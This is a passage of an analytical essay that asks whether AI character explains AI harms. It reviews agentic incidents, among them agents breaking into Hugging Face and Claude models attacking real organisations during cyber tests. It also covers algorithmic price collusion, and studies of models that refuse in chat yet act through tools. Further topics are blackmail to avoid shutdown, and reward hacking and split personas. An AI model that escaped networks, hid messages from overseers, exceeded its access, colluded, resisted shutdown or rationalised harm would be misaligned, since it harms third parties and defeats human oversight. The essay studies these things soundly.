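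Giving AI part of the work also doesn't necessarily make research much faster overall. As a rough upper limit, suppose that AI does a share s of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then proceeds faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

If AI instantly did a quarter of the work, for example, the work would go about 1.33 times as fast. For the pace to double, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the work they lead, or smaller, because AI takes time to do its share and people have to correct its mistakes.

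The danger from automated research is therefore mostly a prediction about more capable systems, but AI inside companies has already caused harm. AISI argues that the incidents of 2026 show that harm may come from capable agents in internal research settings, as well as from people who misuse public models. According to OpenAI, the only people who ever used the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face were a small number of its staff. A theory of what AI does to its users would hardly have applied to that model.

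### Trust in a system without attachment to it

A proponent of the relationship account can reply that people were involved all along, because they connected these systems to networks, trusted the tests and delegated the research. This is factually correct. At OpenAI, people had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face or discover it sooner.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
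|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages in the software store and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the store and scanned the research network | Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found the break-in, took the store offline and blocked the flaws they knew about |
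| 7–8 July | Set up new message boards and found a new way out | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to investigate and connect their agents to the Hugging Face attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI failed to act on several of the warning signs. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in the company's monitoring and governance.

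OpenAI's choices about the tests also mattered. Its staff had switched off the usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do, and agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI estimates that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests. That estimate is preliminary and self-reported, but if it is even roughly right, testing without these protections made a large difference.

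People would probably have given the same access to an equally capable program with no human-like manner, which suggests that a persona did not contribute. OpenAI's staff gave agents shared credentials so that they could fetch software, and officials at AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. OpenAI's staff also misjudged a security alert when they let the June test continue. Neither the company nor investigators reported that an agent had talked anyone into these decisions. These decisions look like ordinary organisational failures of the kind that also happen at chemical plants and hospitals.

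That conclusion is somewhat uncertain because METR did not examine how OpenAI's staff made their decisions. People who work with a polite and helpful assistant every day may gradually become less suspicious of the same model when it works as an agent. A company could test this by having an agent send staff the same access requests in a friendly and a neutral version, then comparing how many of each they approve. A large difference would be good evidence for the relationship account.

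One decision in AISI's account does seem to have depended on trust in a model's character. The institute had not told its agents to avoid social engineering or to limit their use of the internet. It explains that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave well. In other words, its staff had expected the models to behave better than Mythos 5 did.

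This was a professional expectation based on earlier models, and nobody had to feel close to an AI to share it. The staff expected good behaviour learned in one setting to carry over to another. That is better described as a mistake about character than as a relationship with a persona, so it is more relevant to the character account.

To justify concentrating on companions and chatbots, proponents have to show that a system's human-like qualities changed what somebody allowed it to do. Every one of these harms depended on people in the sense that people built the systems and switched them on, but that is no reason for the focus, since the harm from a burst dam also depends on people having built it.

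The two organisations mostly chose other kinds of remedy. OpenAI is restricting its agents' network access, monitoring their reasoning, changing their training and reorganising how it responds to incidents. AISI will require its staff to justify any internet access, watch tests as they run, and check that agents can complete their tasks in the intended way.

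## Optimisers without language in pricing, infrastructure and biological design

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on language models, so a proponent of the character account can always suggest that a trained character affected what they did. That explanation isn't available for optimisers without language, so if persona-focused framings leave out anything important, it should be easiest to see in these systems.

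### Harm from an incomplete objective

These systems search for the actions or designs that score best on a numerical objective, and many use the results of earlier choices to adjust later ones. As in Byrnes's example of the drugged man, the harm comes from what the objective leaves out. Suppose U(a) is the score for an action a, and D(a) is the damage it does to things the score doesn't count. Society would want the system to maximise

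U(a) − D(a)

but the system maximises U(a) alone. If two actions score equally well and one of them poisons a river, the system has no reason to prefer the other. If poisoning the river adds even slightly to the score, the system will choose it. A weak search might never come across that action. A stronger one considers more possibilities, including some that the designers never thought to rule out.

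None of this requires malice or a persona. It can even happen without a mistake, because a company may be content to leave damage to other people out of the system's objective. Pricing is the best-studied example.

### How simple programs learned to charge high prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two firms that sell similar products. Each product costs 1 to make, and in every round each firm's program picks one of 15 prices. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells to this share of potential customers:

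q₁ = exp(8 − 4p₁) / [exp(8 − 4p₁) + exp(8 − 4p₂) + 1]

Its profit per potential customer is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. If each firm maximises its profit given the other's price in a single round, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

Under the formula, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the firms' joint profit from about 45 to 68 for every 100 potential customers. The customers' benefit, by the standard measure for this kind of market, falls from about 72 to 33. Customers lose more than the firms gain, but each program's objective counts only its own firm's profit.

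High prices are normally hard to maintain because each firm is tempted to undercut the other. At the monopoly price, each firm earns about 34 per 100 potential customers. If one cut its price to 1.66, it would earn about 41 in that round and its rival would earn 20. Human competitors usually need an agreement, or at least a believable threat, to resist that temptation.

The programs had neither to begin with. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of how valuable each price seems in each situation. Here the situation was just the two prices from the previous round, so the table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updated one of them:

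new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

The constant α sets how fast each program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose whichever price had the highest value in the table. They were not given the demand formula or told to cooperate, and they could not send each other messages.

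Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (profit reached − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the most closely studied setting, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. The gain fell to 16% when the programs were much more short-sighted, and was also small when they had no memory of past prices. So the high prices do not seem to come just from poor learning.

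But the programs learned very slowly. With middling settings, they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be years in a real market if each round lasted a few minutes. Companies could do some of the training in simulations, although a simulated market may differ from the real one. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices.

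### A punishment that may not exist

Calvano and colleagues also looked at why the programs didn't undercut each other. When they forced one program to lower its price for a round, the other lowered its price too, and then both prices gradually rose again. They concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, as members of a cartel do.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same pattern. But even when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other usually cut its own, though a cartel would have little reason to punish a price increase. In 914 of the pairs, prices returned to the same place from every possible starting point, so any disturbance would have looked like a punishment followed by forgiveness.

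They then froze the programs and calculated the most profitable way to exploit each one. The best strategy raised profits by an average of 17.5%, so the programs could have earned more by departing from the high prices, but they hadn't learned how.

Human-like explanations can mislead. Calvano and colleagues used a precise economic definition of punishment and tested for it, but they may still have credited the pricing programs with a strategy the programs lacked.

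Customers pay the same high price whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects the remedy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs and stopped them from learning further, about 80% of the rise in prices disappeared. The high prices depended on each program facing the partner it had trained with. Even so, a regulator who broke up the pairs might lower prices only briefly if the programs could still learn. Calvano and colleagues had earlier let re-matched programs keep learning, and most of the profit gain came back in less than a tenth of the original training time.

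The choice of algorithm also matters a great deal. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven other learning programs in a market where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. One of them, UCB, kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended up close to the competitive price. The comparison doesn't refute the earlier result, because it left out Q-learning, which had kept prices high even with identical products, but it does show that learning from profits doesn't always lead to high prices.

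### Petrol stations and landlords

Evidence from real markets is harder to get, because companies rarely reveal what software they use. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices.

Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. In Assad's working paper, an earlier version of the study, the estimated increase was 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted it.

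The results suggest that the software weakened competition, because software that was simply better at setting prices would probably have benefited isolated stations too. The results do not show how it might have weakened competition, since the researchers could not inspect the software, which may work quite differently from Q-learning.

The best-known legal case involves RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and government lawyers alleged that the recommendations relied on confidential data from competing landlords, a more ordinary mechanism than software discovering collusion by itself. RealPage settled with the US Department of Justice without admitting liability. The settlement bars its software from using competitors' sensitive data that is less than a year old or relates to active leases (Mondaq, *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*). A judge approved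 the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

In November a federal court also approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million to renters, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. These are large sums for alleged harm by a system with no persona. The lawyers could ask what data went into the software and who had agreed to use it, without needing a theory of its character.

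### The same market with language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in almost the same simulated market. In each round, each model received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. The models could communicate only through their prices, and within 300 rounds they reached prices above the competitive level.

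Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions. In one, they repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability, while in the other they pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices were high under both, but much higher under the first, with profits close to a monopoly's.

Models with the first set of instructions also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The model then set higher prices than before. When they repeated the main experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions, the average price was 1.79, well above the competitive price of 1.47.

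Fish and colleagues told some models that earlier profits are always preferable to later ones, because economic theory predicts that firms compete harder when they care less about the future. Prices hardly changed, and the models wrote about price wars more often. A direct request was more effective in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where agents told only to maximise profit had an average profit gain of 0.20, which fell to zero when they were also told to avoid collusion.

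A Q-learning program cannot read instructions, so to stop it colluding, its owner would have to change the objective, the available prices, the data or the learning procedure. Some of those changes also work on language models. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they chose a new price every round from a full record that included their rival's prices. Models that worked from a summary of their own profits, and chose a mix of prices only once every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. They conclude that a regulator who examines only the model and its instructions could miss what keeps prices high.

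Whether agents collude also depends on their competitors. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told some agents to maximise long-term profit and others short-term profit, and varied the number of agents and how much data they had.

| Agents in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
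| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

Mixing different systems generally kept prices down, but a large language model paired with a small one did about as well as two of equal size, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

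A model's character did occasionally affect its behaviour. While choosing a model for their study, Fish and colleagues had Claude 2.1 set prices for a single firm, and two of its three runs ended because it refused. In one refusal it objected to strategies that might take advantage of consumers. A Q-learning program would never do this, so the character account helps explain these refusals.

But a model's character can also give people false reassurance. When someone asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not. A merchant could believe that answer and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high. It isn't clear that the high prices reflect the agent's character, since Fish and colleagues say nobody knows what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars. It may avoid them because its training data included a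 lot of business advice.

### Cooling, power and trading

Optimisers already control physical equipment. In 2018 Google put an AI system in direct control of the cooling at several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different settings would affect energy use. It then chose the settings that would use the least energy within safety limits. A separate local system checked each choice, and human operators could take back control at any time.

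The safety limits are important because the objective, using less energy, does not include keeping the computers from overheating, so the engineers added that requirement separately. The local checks gave some protection if the engineers had forgotten something or the predictions were wrong.

Financial markets show what can happen when a program lacks such limits. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by several per cent in minutes and then largely recovered, an event now called the flash crash. US regulators found that a large investor had used a program to sell contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. As other traders rushed to buy and sell, volume rose, so the program sold faster while prices were falling. The contracts' price stopped falling after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five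 seconds.

Others dispute how much this one program contributed. It did not learn anything and would hardly count as AI today, but it is a recorded case of a system following its instructions without accounting for something everyone cared about. Prices could move much faster than any person could consider them, and a pause was the remedy that worked.

Most of the concern about AI traders that learn comes from simulations. Fish and colleagues cite research in which Q-learning programs sustained unusually high trading profits, and a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission pointed to such results as a warning. Calvano and colleagues note that slow learning may be less of an obstacle in financial markets, where millions of interactions can occur within days, but they caution that their model does not apply directly to finance.

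The worst possibilities for power grids are also hypothetical. A program that minimises the cost of supplying electricity might have a score that includes fuel and fines but not wear on equipment. It might then run a transformer close to its limit for weeks to save money. If the transformer failed on the hottest day of the year, the program could shift the load to others, causing them to fail as well. A blackout like this could kill people who depend on air conditioning or medical equipment.

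Engineers have good reasons to guard against this scenario, which doesn't require language. But it assumes that nobody set a temperature limit on the transformer, that protective switches did not contain the failure, and that operators did not notice for weeks. The cooling system had equivalents of all three protections. Finding out how often real grid operators leave them out would require looking at particular installations.

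### Models that design genomes and proteins

Biological design is a more serious worry because a living thing can spread. Some models process DNA or protein sequences much as other models process words. Researchers call them language models, but a model trained only on genomes has learned nothing about people and has no human characters to simulate.

These models can be useful in medicine and basic research. *Reinforcement-guided generative protein language models enable de novo design* (Ferraz, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) combines protein models with reinforcement learning to design new outer shells for the viruses that deliver gene therapy. *Language Models for Controllable DNA Sequence Design* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates DNA with requested biological properties. Researchers have also used genome models to design bacteriophages (viruses that infect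 bacteria), according to the title of a 2025 preprint cited in *PhageBench* (2026).

A model that only generates plausible biological sequences is closer to a predictor than an optimiser. It becomes part of an optimiser when researchers score its designs and use the scores to find better ones. The objective can then be incomplete, as a pricing program's can. For example, a score for how well a protein reaches its target might not measure whether the protein is toxic. But unlike a price set by a program, a design does nothing until someone makes it, and laboratories can test it for problems the score missed.

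Deliberate misuse is harder to deal with than an objective that leaves out a harm, because someone could choose harm as the objective.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, finds that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with experiments confirming that it works. It also finds that whole-genome models still have several limitations. But it says the barriers between design and production are falling as better models combine with automated laboratories that build designs, test them and feed the results back.

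This is evidence of a growing capability, but not of a near-catastrophe. Published studies are also an imperfect guide, since anyone who designed a dangerous pathogen would have good reasons not to publish the design.

### Narrow systems, language-model operators and human objectives

Proponents of a focus on personas can reply that these systems are too narrow to be a major threat. A Q-learning program that chooses among 15 prices cannot break into a server or invent a weapon. It learns only which of those prices to charge, so it can't learn to resist being switched off. This is a strong reply to fears that such an optimiser might take over, and the narrowness of today's systems distinguishes them from the ruthless superintelligence that Byrnes predicts.

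However, a narrow system can have wide effects if it controls something important. A program that only opens and closes valves could flood a town. Many copies of the same narrow program could also fail together, or affect each other in ways that nobody would find by testing one copy alone, as the petrol stations suggest.

Another reply is that language-model agents increasingly operate these tools, so the agents' personas affect how the tools are used. Bichler and colleagues mention AI vendors' plans for shopping agents that connect to pricing systems and prepare price changes for a person to approve. A conscientious agent might notice that a pricing tool was overcharging people during a flood and stop it. A reckless agent might remove the limits on a cooling system, and a hostile one might attack the system, as models have already attacked simulated industrial networks.

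The operator's character could matter a great deal, but it would not change how the tool searches. An honest agent that trusted a bad objective could do as much harm as a careless engineer who trusted it. If a company connects the optimiser directly to sensors and switches, there may be no language model involved. Even Marks and colleagues expect their account to be weaker for models trained on such unfamiliar input.

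People still choose the objectives. The owner of a pricing program decides that it should maximise profit, and someone at the investment firm chose to sell at 9% of volume. This helps in deciding who is responsible. As a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues said, "'The model did it' is not compliance."

But choosing an objective does not mean choosing all its consequences. Maximising profit is a normal and legal aim for a shop, and the two shops in these experiments never agreed to raise prices. Their owners would need to test the programs together to find out how they interact. Calvano and colleagues point out that regulators could also do this by obtaining a company's algorithm and running it in a simulated copy of its market, which is impossible with human managers.

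The best evidence of harm from these systems concerns money. High prices can hurt many people without anyone noticing, and a general theory of AI harm would be flawed if it left these systems out. But high prices are far from a catastrophe, and so was the flash crash. It is plausible from an engineering standpoint, but still speculative, that a grid controller without language could kill large numbers of people. The idea that a system without language could escape human control altogether is conjecture about systems very different from these.

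Biological design models have the clearest route to mass death, but for now it also requires a laboratory that can produce a pathogen and someone who wants one or is careless enough to make one. Controls on who can use the models and who can order DNA would address that danger directly, whereas giving a genome model a kinder character would not make sense.

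## Whether character trained in conversation carries over to other work

A kinder character might make a coding agent safer, though it would not make a genome model safer. But developers have mostly taught models good behaviour through conversation, while agents spend their time running commands and reading the results. The character account therefore applies to agents only if the good behaviour carries over to this work.

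Researchers tested this in several ways in 2026, and their results seem to conflict.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools in six fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Most requests were for things the models should not have touched, such as patient records. Across 17,420 results, they recorded separately whether a model tried to use a forbidden tool and whether its final message refused the request.

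All six models sometimes refused a harmful request but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Even when instructed to check that each action was authorised, they did this 219 times, in about 5% of the harmful requests. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases where it refused (79%), while Claude did so in 7%.

These figures may overstate the gap between what models say and what they do. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the last message, so a model that opened a file, saw what was in it and then refused to pass it on would count as refusing in words while acting anyway. In 76% of the 219 cases, the model made just one forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira think a single call is hard to explain as exploration, but it also fits a model that looked once and then decided not to continue. Still, a model that sends money or deletes a file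 can't undo it by refusing afterwards.

Claude's good results came largely from avoiding tools. With neutral instructions, it made no forbidden calls in 80% of harmful requests, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it used no tools in 74% of all harmful requests. When they used at least one tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair to Claude, since it may decline requests by not using tools.

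Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat and tool use more directly. They wrote 2,304 prompts in sets of three, putting the same request to the models in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools and added pressure. The five open models they tested refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. Of the requests each model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available, even without added pressure.

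Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model, had the worst result, and Command R 7B, one of the two smallest, had the best. But Command R used tools in only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The wording of the requests may also explain some of the difference, because only the versions with tools, not the chat versions, named particular tools.

Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with refusal. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. In a random pair of one safe and one unsafe response, the pattern was weaker in the unsafe one 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. But restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented only a minority of unsafe tool calls in most models, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. So the mechanism behind refusals in chat affects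 whether a model acts, but seems to contribute little to choosing a safer action.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) ran a simpler test in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They told two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, that no bank transfer could exceed $1,000 and that splitting a larger one was forbidden. They then ran 1,500 trials with five kinds of request. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, and Mistral did so in at most 18% of cases. With a tool for making transfers, Llama broke the rules or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, and Mistral in 0% to 76%.

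A model without tools only has to describe the limit correctly, which is easier than keeping to it while completing a task. The customers' requests were also ordinary, so many of these failures may reflect carelessness more than bad values. Oddly, Llama broke the rules least often when a request described an emergency, in 12% of cases, compared with 63% when nothing unusual was happening. Perhaps an urgent plea looks more like the requests that models learn to refuse in safety training.

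### The same models with robot arms

Robot control is further from chat than office software is. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on five dangerous tasks. One was to stab a doll, and the other four sounded harmless, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a power bank in water. The researchers kept the models and tasks the same and changed how the models responded.

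| What the model produced | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Text instructions for a user | 73% |
| A text plan, after being told it controls a robot | 84% |
| A program that moves a simulated robot | 25% |
| Gripper movements, based on camera images | 19% |
| Gripper movements, with a list of the objects as well | 18% |
| Joint movements, based on camera images | 19% |

Results on real robots were similar. Six models controlling a gripper refused in 18% of 612 trials, and three controlling the joints refused in 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

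Sun and colleagues conclude that safety training in text fails to carry over to action. They rule out missing information as the whole explanation, because models that moved the gripper never refused to heat the can, even with the list of objects. Models that had the same list but wrote a plan as a robot refused in 51 of 70 samples.

Their records of the real trials suggest that much of the failure came before any moral choice. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and the ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to mix them in 18 of those 21. In the 174 real trials where a model agreed to heat the can, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models bring up these dangers in chat.

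The clearest evidence of a change in values is from GPT-5.6 Sol. It had always refused in text, but in three real trials it identified the doll correctly and stabbed it anyway. However, stabbing a doll hurts nobody, and both Claude models were willing to explain how whenever a user asked in text. The study is also small, with one wording per task.

The robot endangers people nearby whether it is cruel or just fails to predict what happens to a heated can. But the developer needs to know which, since more training in kindness won't help a model that doesn't recognize the danger.

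### A character that fades in email

Refusal is only one part of a character. Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models to adopt characters such as a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving one, and trained a classifier to recognise the character from a model's chat replies. In a later experiment, models with ten of these characters acted as agents that used several tools and then sent an email. The experiment tested whether the same classifier could recognise the character from the email.

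A perfect score would be 1, and guessing would give about 0.09. The classifier scored 0.86 to 0.94 on chat replies but 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails. A follow-up test suggested that most of the drop came from the agent's instructions and tools, and the rest from writing an email.

This is fairly weak evidence about danger, because a sarcastic assistant that drops the sarcasm in a business email is behaving sensibly. The classifier had also learned from chat, so it may have missed signs of character that look different in an email. The characters still carried over to the emails in part, since models without the character training scored close to chance.

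### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Anthropic has the best evidence that training a model in conversation can improve its behavior as an agent. In 2025 it reported that, in a fictional scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's own models did this.

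They mostly blame a gap in the training of the Claude 4 models, because the great majority of the safety data was ordinary chat that didn't show an agent using tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from predicting text, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and behaved as AI characters in such stories often do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

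This supports the critics on an important point. Anthropic's chat training had been good enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for agents.

The researchers then tried to repair the model with different kinds of data. They averaged the results of three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct in the tests |
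|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million | 1% |
| Chat in which the AI advises users about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training the model on thousands of examples of the right action barely helped. Examples that also included good reasons for the action worked far better. A small set of conversations about other people's problems, with no tools, worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the tests.

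In those conversations, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate rose to 19%, so the conversations' focus on ethics wasn't the only reason they worked.

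The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated check of its behaviour than models trained on scenarios like the tests. We would expect this if it had learned something general about how to behave, as the persona selection model predicts. Anthropic also reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI, though most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

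In one experiment, the researchers took conversations in which a user made a harmful request, added descriptions of irrelevant tools, and made the system prompts more varied. Models trained on these conversations as well as plain ones improved faster in the agentic tests. The effect was small but statistically significant, and the more varied system prompts may account for some of it. A plausible explanation is that a model that has only ever refused requests in plain chat learns, in part, to associate refusing with plain chat.

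These results warrant caution, partly because the tests and the advice, despite their different formats, both involved a temptation to break rules for a good cause. Anthropic also designed the training, the tests and most of the measurements. The improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it had no obvious tendency to undo them. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it.

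### Rewarding good behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to use reinforcement learning itself to spread good behaviour. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual training with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

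The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and usefulness, and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It also deceived less when using tools, although the researchers had not trained it to behave well during tool use.

To see how far the effect could spread, they trained another model whose extra conversations were all about health. It beat the ordinary model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, where a model can only succeed by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, which is a large improvement but still a poor result.

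The researchers trained a third model on the same varied conversations as the first, but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on a representative set of tests. So the improvement came from what the researchers rewarded, not from the subject matter.

The new model behaved better partly because it refused more often. Refusals on the alignment tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, with an especially large increase on the test of deceptive tool use. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, including the one for deceptive tool use.

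The model may also have learned to recognise tests, so the researchers looked separately at 16 tests based on real use of OpenAI's products. The new model did better on 14 of them, but the average improvement in this group was only 3.6 points. The effect is therefore unlikely to be entirely an artefact, but it may well be smaller outside artificial tests.

### Good in chat, reckless in code

Both companies showed that the effects of good training can spread, but neither tested whether they still do when a model is also rewarded for bad behaviour. That situation is the subject of an influential worry about split personas. *RL creates split personas*, an essay with no new experiments, applies the persona selection model to cases where developers also train a model on tasks it can cheat at.

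The essay argues that a model rewarded for cheating learns both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in tasks like the one where it cheated. Safety training in chat works against the general lesson, because the model meets many situations where cheating is unrewarded or penalized. It has much less effect on the narrower lesson, because tasks of that kind never come up in chat.

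A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose a model's tendency to cheat is the sum of a part shared by all settings and a part specific to the setting, and that a total of x means it cheats with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The model starts at −4 everywhere, so it cheats about 2% of the time. Training on hackable coding tasks then adds 2 to the shared part and 3 to the part specific to coding. Safety training in chat subtracts 2 from the shared part. In chat the total is back at −4, so a test there would not detect a problem. In coding the total is −1, and the model cheats about 27% of the time.

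On this view, a model learns to adopt whatever persona and beliefs about its surroundings best earn the reward in a given setting. Reinforcement learning doesn't require these personas to be consistent with each other. The writer suspects that no amount of safety training will produce a reliably good model if developers also reward bad behaviour elsewhere, though more safety training probably makes the bad behaviour harder to learn.

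The essay also predicts that strengthening a model's good character will produce more self-serving reasoning. A model with firm values is very unlikely to write "I will now do something bad", so training has little chance to reward that. Training can more easily reward reasoning that concludes the bad action is fine, for instance because the user secretly wants it or because the situation isn't real.

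The writer is quite confident that this is a sensible way to think about the problem but says it is far from proven. The view fits well with the local personas that Zhao and Wu proposed. It also keeps much of the persona selection model, since training still selects characters, but it drops the assumption that there is one Assistant whose traits hold in every kind of work.

### Real break-ins during simulated ones

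A mistake at Anthropic tested whether character trained in conversation carries over to other work. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

In each case, Claude had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of data. The prompt said that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the tests, it did have access. Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

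- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** put a malicious software package on a public website, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution".
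- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then worked out that the company was real and stopped.

Mythos 5 had the right values in its reasoning, at least nominally, but got around them by changing its view of the facts. It decided that the internet must be fake because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections. It also took the machines' date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the situation. It never reconsidered, even when real computers began to install the package.

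Split personas would explain this. Suppose that in training a model can earn rewards by hacking targets that look real, that honest methods are harder, and that it never loses reward by mistaking a real target for a fake one. Training would then always favor the conclusion "this is a simulation". The model might still judge the same evidence sensibly when someone asks about it in chat.

Anthropic's own explanation in July was less worrying. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompt had told Claude there was no internet access and such tests normally contain realistic details. It did say that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour by going to such lengths to publish the package.

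The false prompt is a good excuse for believing in a simulation at first, but not for Opus 4.7 continuing after it realised it wasn't in one. It also doesn't apply to the incident at AISI in which Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software maintainer, because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.

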